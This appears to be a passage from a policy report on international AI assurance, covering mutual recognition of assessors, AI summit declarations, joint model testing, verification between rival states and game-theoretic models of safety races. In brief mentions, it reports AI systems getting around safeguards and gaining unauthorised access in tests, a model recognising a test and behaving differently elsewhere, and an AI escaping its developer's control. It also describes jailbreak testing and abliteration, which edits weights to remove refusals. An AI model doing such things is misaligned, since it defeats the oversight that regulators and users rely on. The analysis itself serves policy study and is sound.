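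Other governments have joined gradually. At least eight, including South Korea, Mexico and Kenya, are affiliates, which can use the reports without helping to run the programme. The EU and the United Kingdom are observers. At a meeting in Kyoto in June 2026, the United Kingdom and South Korea expressed interest in full membership, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026). The EU was still comparing its rules with the audit's requirements, and MedTech Europe, a trade association, asked manufacturers to let European officials watch combined audits. Regulators seem to gain confidence in each other more through slow, practical work like this than by signing an agreement.

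### Who vouches for the assessors

All three arrangements need someone to confirm that foreign assessors are competent. Accreditation bodies do this through an international network, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. On 1 January 2026 it took over from two older networks, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories and the International Accreditation Forum for certifiers. Teams from several countries examine how a national accreditation body works. If the body passes, the other members treat the laboratories or certifiers it has accredited as equivalent to their own.

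Regulators usually want more than accreditation. NIST monitors accredited American assessors itself, and CSEC requires a licence on top of accreditation. When an industry association suggested that OSHA accept tests from any laboratory accredited under ILAC's scheme, OSHA replied that it would first have to establish that these laboratories were as effective as the ones it recognised.

Their caution is understandable, because accreditation bodies can apply the same standard differently. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, held a workshop in April 2026 on the EU's new cybersecurity certificates. Two years after the scheme's adoption, its members still had to harmonise how they accredited the laboratories, even though they share a legal system and a scheme and have worked together for decades.

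For AI, this work has barely begun. UKAS, the British accreditation body, brought together accreditation bodies, assessors, standards organisations and research institutes in the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium. Its chair, Adam Leon Smith, says its aims include mutual recognition of AI certificates and a framework for the skills that AI assessors need. The skills framework will probably have to come first, since a country cannot easily recognise foreign assessors' competence before anyone has defined it.

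### What makes AI harder

A certificate describes a product as it was when tested. The laboratories that OSHA recognises therefore visit factories, typically two to four times a year, to check that the product being made still matches the one they tested. A developer can change an AI model overnight without telling the hospital that uses it. Common Criteria certificates stay on the public list for five years unless extended, which would be far too long for a model that its developer replaces every few months.

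An AI certificate would therefore have to name an exact version, and someone would have to check that customers were still getting that version. If the triage firm's model changed four times a year and each version needed a new assessment, the firm would pay 168,000 euros a year even with recognition. Regulators could reduce this cost by agreeing in advance which changes need only a partial retest.

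AI systems also behave differently in different places. A kettle that is safe in Lyon is safe in Chicago once adapted to the local voltage, but a triage tool that works on notes in French may fail on notes in Wolof, or in a hospital where nurses write much less. Country B could accept the foreign laboratory's findings on cybersecurity and record keeping, but test the tool's accuracy on its own patients' records. If this local test cost 12,000 euros in each of the four other countries, the firm's total would rise from 42,000 to 90,000 euros, still well below 150,000.

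Secrecy is a harder problem for frontier models. A regulator relying on a foreign test wants to know exactly what the testers did, but a report on how they got a model to help with a biological weapon is also a set of instructions for doing so. The 1998 agreement protects trade secrets that the two sides exchange, which mostly hurt one company if they leak, but a leaked method for getting around a model's safeguards could hurt anyone. Governments that trust each other can have their institutes test a model together, but a summary safe to send to other governments may contain too little detail to convince them.

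AI has few accredited assessors, and companies don't yet describe their assurance work consistently. By June 2025, 20 organisations had submitted reports under a voluntary G7 framework for developers and users of advanced AI. Partnership on AI's *Building a Robust AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025) found several inconsistencies among these reports and called for common definitions of the different kinds of assurance. Without such definitions, a regulator who reads that a foreign company has had an "external evaluation" cannot tell whether it involved a month of testing or an afternoon of discussion.

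These obstacles apply least to audits of how a company manages its AI, which change slowly and reveal few dangerous secrets. Countries could therefore start with an arrangement like the medical device programme, perhaps based on ISO/IEC 42001.

### Whether firms would choose the most lenient assessor

If Country B accepts results from twenty countries, a firm with a weak product can look for the most lenient laboratory in any of them. The firm pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that fails too many products loses customers to one that fails fewer. Faveri and colleagues hope that more consistent rules will discourage companies from shopping for the most convenient regulator, but even perfectly consistent rules would not stop them from shopping for an assessor.

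Companies seem to choose among countries. The evaluation company atsec worked under the German, Swedish and Italian security schemes for many years. Its *One Year of EUCC* reports more than 122 evaluations in Germany, 91 in Sweden and 23 in Italy. Yet of the 52 products from this work on the American government's list, 33 came through Sweden, 15 through Italy and only 4 through Germany. This suggests that the choice of scheme depends on more than a company's location. It is not evidence of leniency, because the schemes may differ in speed, price or the kinds of product they handle.

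Peer review is the usual remedy. Before a country can issue Common Criteria certificates, experts from other members follow at least two of its certifications on site. They return periodically, and according to CSEC they may review at least one certificate from each private certifier. This should expose an assessor who doesn't know how to do the work, but it is less likely to catch one who takes care with the sampled certificate and rushes the rest. Reviewers may also be reluctant to be harsh because their own country will be reviewed in turn.

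Under the 1998 agreement, a government can have a foreign assessor suspended even if the other side disagrees. It must give written reasons for doubting the assessor's competence. If the joint committees cannot agree on what to do within about 20 days, the assessor is suspended as soon as that government asks. But someone first has to notice the problem, and certificates issued before the suspension normally remain valid.

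Governments could notice a lenient assessor sooner if they retested some tools at random. Suppose each of the four countries that recognise the first country's assessments fully retests 5 per cent of the tools it accepts. This would add an average of 6,000 euros to the cost of each tool, bringing the total to 48,000 euros. If a lenient assessor passed 20 defective tools and all of them went on sale in the four countries, the chance that at least one would be retested is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98 per cent. Random retesting works less well against an assessor with few customers, and it fails if the retest misses the same flaw.

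Limits by risk level restrict the damage a lenient assessor abroad can do, even if nobody catches it. The Common Criteria's cap at level 2 and the FDA's separate radiation inspections both work this way. The drawback is that companies still have to repeat the most expensive assessments, though for AI this may be worthwhile. A country could accept a foreign audit of the triage firm's complaint handling with occasional spot checks, run its own accuracy tests in its own hospitals, and refuse to rely on any foreign laboratory's finding that a frontier model will not help someone build a weapon.

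## What governments have agreed, and why rivals doubt each other's compliance

A government may want another country to test for weapons risks even if it refuses to rely on results from that country's laboratories. Since 2023, governments have promised one another various kinds of AI assurance, mostly in non-binding declarations. Neither the United States nor China signed the most detailed declaration, the Paris Call of November 2026.

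| Date | Agreement | Who signed | What it promises about assurance | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Work on evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | Published limits on severe risks | No |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | The EU, the US, the UK and others | Assessment of risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, once a state ratifies it |
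| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | 58 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Broad principles | No |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Voluntary cooperation | No |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 countries, later 38 | Help for members in developing AI | Yes, as to membership |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at its launch | Testing before release, independent evaluation, incident reports | No |
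| November 2026 | Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | A common evaluation framework and standard publication of results | No |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in 2023, the British government got the United States and China to sign the same text on the dangers of frontier AI. The signatories agreed that these models could cause catastrophic harm and that developers should test them for safety, but left each country to decide how. At the same summit, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

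In Seoul six months later, companies made more specific promises than governments did. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI from China, promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own level, so a company that sets a lenient one can easily keep the promise. The newsletter article *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* notes that both summits produced broad agreement to address the risks but avoided binding rules.

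The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, shifted from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the American think tank CSIS. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that the final statement had 58 signatories. It called for a global dialogue on governance and warned against market concentration. The summit also set up an observatory for AI's energy use.

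The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's statement. According to the German broadcaster DW (2025), Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. The British government objected that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance. Signatures on a statement this general are poor evidence of which countries take assurance seriously. Britain had by then built one of the world's leading institutes for testing frontier models, while China signed without taking on any new duty to test anything.

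A year later in New Delhi, nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. Some companies also promised to improve how they evaluate models in different languages, which matters to countries whose languages most tests don't cover.

The main exception to the pattern of voluntary agreements is the convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The convention obliges states that ratify it to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it exempts national security, and it lets each state choose whether to apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. It also contains no test or threshold, so a state could comply fully and still have no evidence about whether a frontier model can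 help someone build a weapon.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

By September 2026 safety had returned to the agenda. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives as a reason that AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Leaders from 20 countries, including Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, signed at the launch, as did the president of the European Commission. The list remained open, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day.

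The leaders called on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They called on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also called on UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

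Asking companies for "mandatory" testing is odd, because a company can always drop a rule it imposed on itself. Only governments can force an unwilling developer to test, and the signatories did not promise to do so. They also don't govern the countries where most frontier models come from. Their strongest legal power over American developers is probably the EU's AI Act.

The proposed institution would be a bigger change, because none of the earlier summits created a body that could verify anything. But the leaders only asked UN members to "explore" the idea, and did not specify the thresholds or what states would do after convening.

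### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which builds on the Call for Control and the earlier summits.

The Dutch foreign ministry's version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom,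 and ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists date from 10 November. The United States did not sign, although Bessent was present, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

Much depends on the verbs. The signatories "commit" to some things and merely "recognize the value" of others.

| Subject | What the signatories promise | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | To establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | The deadline, the pass marks and who will write it |
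| Publication | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Who decides which findings are sensitive |
| Independent evaluators | Developers will support their work "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | When it is appropriate, and who is qualified |
| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to stop the models they control, even during training | When they must use them |
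| Incidents | To share information and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | Whether there will be a mechanism |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for raising concerns | Which concerns count as systemic |

The common framework would concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI, where countries with different values are most likely to agree. The signatories also expect to develop shared technical standards and evaluation tools, so the framework could cover test methods, which were left out of earlier declarations, though it does not yet cover thresholds.

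Publishing results in a standard format would help people outside these negotiations. The triage firm, for example, has to choose a frontier model for its tool and may want to know which is easier for attackers to manipulate. Today one developer might report the share of attacks that succeeded, while another reports only that outside experts found no serious problems. A standard format could make the two comparable if it included the number of attacks tried and the testers' skill. But the signatories will publish only non-sensitive findings, and evidence that a model can help with a biological weapon is sensitive almost by definition. A missing result could therefore mean that nobody ran the test or that the result was alarming.

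The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. How much this requires depends on the standards in each country. In the EU, the commitment repeats what the law already requires. The US federal government has set no general safety standard for frontier models, so OpenAI and Anthropic could comply strictly at home by following state laws alone.

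The commitment has another gap for open-weight models, because it covers only operations within the developer's control. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers but not copies that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which means editing the model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open models, and they propose no specific remedy. Several of the companies that signed, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, release open-weight models.

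CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the Paris Call lacks teeth. The Call has no penalties, no shared limits on risk and no body to check whether anyone keeps the promises, so a developer that published nothing for a year would suffer little more than embarrassment.

Voluntary promises can still lead to laws. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California has required large developers to do so since January 2026. Legislators who cannot write tests themselves could also refer to a common evaluation framework. The absence of the American and Chinese governments matters more than that of Google and Meta. Both companies must meet the AI Act's duties in Europe whether they sign or not, but no other law covers what developers in the United States and China build for internal or military use.

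### What joint tests have found

The Paris signatories want to rely partly on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes that test AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name a year later. Its ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

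The network's most useful work for assurance has been its joint tests, in which institutes from several countries evaluate the same models and compare results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to add facts missing from a source text. They found that even small differences in test setup could affect the scores.

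In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which examined whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi, Telugu and Malay. The prompts covered privacy violations, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both people and another language model judged whether the answers were acceptable.

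The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge, measured against human verdicts, both varied with the language and the kind of harm. The participants concluded that they needed translations suited to the local culture, clearer guidelines for the human judges and tougher checks on the AI judge's instructions. So if a model seems less safe in Telugu than in French, for example, the cause may be the model, the translation or a stricter judge.

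The third exercise, in 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cyberattacks. The participants focused on problems of method rather than the models' scores because the science was so new. The network's exercises have therefore revealed more about why testers' results differ than by how much.

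Test settings can greatly change the success rate an institute reports for an agent. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a test computer on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20 per cent. An institute that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Both are correct, but a minister who sees only the two percentages could easily conclude that one institute is incompetent or is protecting a national company.

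These institutes belong to friendly governments and want to agree. They can share code, ask each other about odd results and run the test again. Rival governments would have the same technical problems without the goodwill, so they would need to agree on the test settings in writing before testing. The network's reports on the second and third exercises do not list the United States, which helped lead the pilot, as a participant.

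### Shanghai, Paris and the American grouping

China has meanwhile set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the founding members signed its agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai, was still preparing to start full operations.

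The organisation has a firmer legal basis than the Paris Call because it rests on an agreement between states and will have a permanent headquarters. But its stated aims are more about access to AI than evidence about it. China wants the organisation to help countries in the Global South develop AI and to promote a "fair and reasonable" framework for global governance. It has announced no common tests or requirements for independent evaluation.

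That emphasis may suit the many governments that cannot yet test AI systems themselves. The Call for Control's signatories asked for scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in all regions, but pledged no money for it. If China pays for training and equipment while Western governments mostly offer principles, poorer countries could reasonably choose Shanghai without preferring Chinese views on assurance.

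The United States has led another grouping around the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns supply chains. An agreement of this kind is mainly about securing the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs, and doesn't show that AI models are safe. It could still matter to assurance indirectly, because if governments ever check compliance through AI chips, they will need the cooperation of the countries that design and manufacture them.

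These groups compete for members and for influence over which rules become normal, but their work differs enough that they could also complement each other. Laboratories the Shanghai organisation helped build could use the network's test methods. A common incident reporting form would be an even easier start, because each group could keep its own rules on who must report. The main obstacles are political. Chinese officials may not want to adopt methods from a network that did not include China, and Western governments may doubt results from laboratories that China funds.

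The United Nations is the most obvious place for them to meet, but the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) describes the Council's session on AI on 23 September 2026 as unprecedented. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai, and in November he urged states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year (Euronews, *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial*, 2026).

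The G20, a forum of large economies, includes both countries and works by consensus. The United Kingdom wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United Kingdom is also building support in smaller steps. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued three days after the Paris meeting, covers AI security, international governance, computing power and defence.

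### What the United States and China have told each other

The United States and China, the two governments with the most advanced AI, have also talked directly. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

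President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported the same month that no written statement mentioned this.

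An incident channel can work without much trust. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in both countries, each government would want the other to know quickly that the attack was an accident. The channel would be less reliable for incidents that embarrass one side and do not affect the other, because the embarrassed government could keep quiet.

Nobody outside the talks knows what the "joint guardrails" are, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether either government is complying with them. The military promise is clearer but very hard to check. An officer could be involved in the decision by studying each target for an hour before approving it, or by approving forty targets a minute because the software recommends them. Even if the two governments agreed on which of these satisfies the promise, a software update could remove the officer from the process the day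 after an inspection.

### The assurance dilemma

The United States and China may both sincerely prefer that neither race ahead without safeguards, and still refuse to hold back. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse cite an interview in which Vance was asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. A Chinese official could give the same answer about the United States.

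To escape this assurance dilemma, a government has to show that it is complying today, even though it may be running thousands of computers that its rival has never seen. It must also convince the rival that it will still comply after an election, a military crisis or a breakthrough that makes cheating more tempting. Inspection can help show current compliance, but governments mostly rely on detecting later changes early enough to respond.

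The history of arms control gives rivals reason to doubt each other's compliance. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The comparison is not entirely fair, because inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can find germs in a laboratory, and AI is more like the germs in being hard to inspect.

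### What verification would have to show

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size until it had passed a safety test. Each country's inspectors would need to know where the other's large data centres were, what the chips in them were doing, and whether the model the other country later used was the one that had been tested.

Computing power is the best place to start. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse compare AI chips with uranium, since only a few companies can make advanced chips and governments can count them. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide. But the comparison fails when inspectors need to know how the chips have been used. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and weapons need much higher enrichment than power stations do, but a chip that trained a forbidden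 model looks the same as one that served a permitted chatbot.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a three-part scheme that would let inspectors check how a model was trained. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the training, so that inspectors could later repeat small parts of it and check the results against the fingerprints. Governments would track chip sales, so that nobody could train a model on chips that inspectors did not know about. The scheme would fail if a country had a large hidden stock of chips, and governments would need a way to deal with the millions of chips already in use.

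The inspectors would also have to find a violation in time. Nuclear inspectors plan their visits around "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can estimate this reliably for AI, because new capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Suppose inspectors visit a data centre every month and each visit has an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden training run. They would have a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of detecting a run that lasted a year, but only a 49 per cent chance of detecting one that lasted three months.

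More frequent or more sensitive checks would help, but they also produce more false alarms. If inspectors checked 50 data centres every month and wrongly suspected a violation in 1 check out of 100, they would raise about six false alarms a year even if nobody cheated. Each could become a diplomatic crisis unless the two governments had agreed on how to investigate it.

Even perfect inspectors could confirm only that a developer ran the agreed test and that the model passed. If the model recognised the test and behaved differently elsewhere, both governments would be unsafe despite keeping the agreement. To be assured about its rival, a government therefore needs the same assurance about how a model behaves that a hospital or regulator wants. Some agreements avoid this problem, such as a limit on the size of training runs, which requires no judgement about a model's behaviour. However, like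 the EU's and California's computing thresholds, such a limit could miss very capable models.

### Inspection and secrecy

Arms control monitoring that is strong enough to catch cheating can also expose the inspected country's military weaknesses, while weaker monitoring can let a rival cheat. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this conflict prevents many agreements that both sides would otherwise want.

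The conflict is severe for AI because the same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies. A developer's training methods are very valuable to its competitors, and anyone who copied its model's weights would have the whole model.

Inspectors have sometimes been able to confirm one fact while learning little else. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors at a Soviet factory could X-ray part of a missile's container to confirm that the missile inside was not a banned type, without taking it apart. An equivalent for AI would confirm that a training run stayed below the limit without revealing the data, the code or the model's purpose.

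Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour building such checks into the chips. In the design they describe, a secure processor would monitor what went into and out of each chip and block computations that broke the agreed rules, such as a training run that continued before the model had passed a required test. The check would happen on the chip, so no information about the work would have to leave the building. A group of authorised countries would have to approve any change to the rules, and a chip would disable itself if it detected tampering. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but these proofs still need too much computing power for most AI uses.

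Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse consider this design technically feasible, though they do not claim that anyone has built it at scale. The political objection may be harder to meet, because whoever controls the rules that can stop a chip from working could use them against a rival, and American companies design most of the leading AI chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American politicians had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. Publishing the full design, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose, would let Chinese engineers look for weaknesses in it, but they would still have to confirm that the chips from the factory matched the design. The United States would have the same worry about chips made in China.

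Governments can do some checking without the other side's permission. The American testing centre CAISI has evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese testers have less access to the leading American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer them in China. If the two governments let each other's institutes test models already on sale, they would expose far fewer secrets than by allowing data centre inspections, but neither would learn anything about the other country's unreleased models.

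## How competition can reduce spending on assurance

A government that cannot tell whether its rival is holding back has less reason to hold back itself, and companies have the same problem with their competitors. In most mathematical models of AI races, competition can leave developers with less assurance than all of them would prefer. When this happens varies between models, mainly because they make different assumptions about what assurance costs, what a developer gains by being first, and who suffers when something goes wrong.

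### A game between two developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing similar AI systems, and each expects to earn 5 million euros. Assurance costs each company 2 million. If only one skips it, that company gets to market first and takes 1 million from the other. Unassured systems can also cause accidents that scare customers away from the whole industry, so each company that skips assurance costs A and B 2 million each in expected harm. The table shows what A and B earn, in millions of euros.

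| | B assures | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A assures | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A skips | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B assures its system, A earns 3 by doing the same and 4 by skipping assurance. If B skips, A earns nothing by assuring and 1 by skipping. A earns 1 more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both skip and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each if both had assured their systems. This is a race to the bottom, in which competitors each cut protection because the others might, until all have less than they would prefer.

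By skipping, A saves 2 in costs and either gains 1 in sales or avoids losing it. Its own negligence costs it only 2, because B bears the other 2. In general, a developer in this game skips assurance if

C + T > H

where C is the cost of assurance, T is the value of the sales that change hands, and H is the harm that a developer's negligence does to the developer itself. Competition enters through T. If no sales changed hands, A would save 2 and lose 2, and would have no reason to prefer either choice. A single company that owned both systems would assure both, because it would earn 6 instead of 2.

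Trust alone does not help, since A would skip even if it were certain that B would assure. But suppose courts judge negligence partly by what competitors do, so that a developer that skips while its rival assures pays an extra 2 in damages and earns 2 instead of 4. A now prefers to assure if B assures (3 against 2) and to skip if B skips (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Trust now matters, because A will pay for assurance if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

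### Why AI firms bear little of the harm

Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for much of the harm they cause. They argue that these pressures are weaker in AI.

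A hospital that cannot judge how safe a triage tool is will not pay more for a safer one. The developer may not know either, and could underinvest because it is overconfident. Harm also often falls on people who neither built nor bought the system. When a court uses biased software to decide who stays in jail before trial, for example, the bias hurts defendants more than the court. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If an accident would do 100 billion euros of damage and the developer is worth 10 billion, the developer leaves nine-tenths of the damage out of its calculations.

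Governments could correct this, but they would need to understand the technology well. Companies can also move to other countries, so governments may change their rules to attract business or to spread those rules abroad (regulatory competition).

Askell and colleagues list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, and each corresponds to a number in the game. One number is A's estimate of the probability that B will cooperate. The other four are A's possible earnings. Cooperation becomes more attractive if A earns more from cooperating (the 3 or the 0) or less from skipping (the 4 or the 1). A fine for skipping lowers both the 4 and the 1.

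Companies that agree on a minimum level of safety can still compete on everything else. Antitrust law complicates such agreements because it exists to stop companies from escaping competition that benefits customers, such as a price war. Industry self-regulation also has a mixed record. Askell and colleagues contrast the American nuclear industry's inspection body with a chemical industry programme that people generally consider less successful. The nuclear body may have done better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

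All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. A developer's staff have some interest in attributing shortcuts to competitive pressure, since this puts part of the blame on rivals. But the three also expect companies to behave better than the theory predicts, because employees care about more than profit.

### How far safety can fall

In the two-developer game, developers do all of their assurance or none, but real developers can do a little more or a little less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety precautions in general, of which assurance is one part, and lets the level of precaution vary continuously. Assurance may be among the first precautions a hurried developer cuts, since a test that finds no fault adds nothing to the product.

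In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins the race. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by lowering its safety level.

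The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, two teams might both begin at complete safety without knowing how capable they are, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, which is 1 here, so the team gains about 0.0067. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the team loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its precautions.

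The other team does the same. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, until the gain and the loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*) = 1.5/2 = 0.75. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 25 per cent.

The table gives the probability of disaster for this case and two variations, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues and keeping *µ* at 1.5.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
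|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Less hostility never raises the risk. More teams usually raise it, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak.

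Less obviously, information can lead teams to cut precautions. A team that knows it is weak cuts them to compensate, and a team that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Teams are safest when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real developers. The model is more useful for showing the direction of each effect.

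*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model and also finds that having more competitors is dangerous. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

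When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each would expect to lose from reaching AGI. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part. By staying out, a firm would avoid little of the harm and give up its chance of winning.

Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. A firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too. But in the two-developer game, B's restraint does not change A's best choice. Whether restraint spreads therefore depends on the details of the competition, and theory alone cannot show which model fits the AI industry better.

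### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck and apply the model to two states developing a dangerous military technology. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

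*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) + *e*^(*mk*ⱼ))

Here *e* is the usual mathematical constant, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and an 88 per cent chance if *m* is 20.

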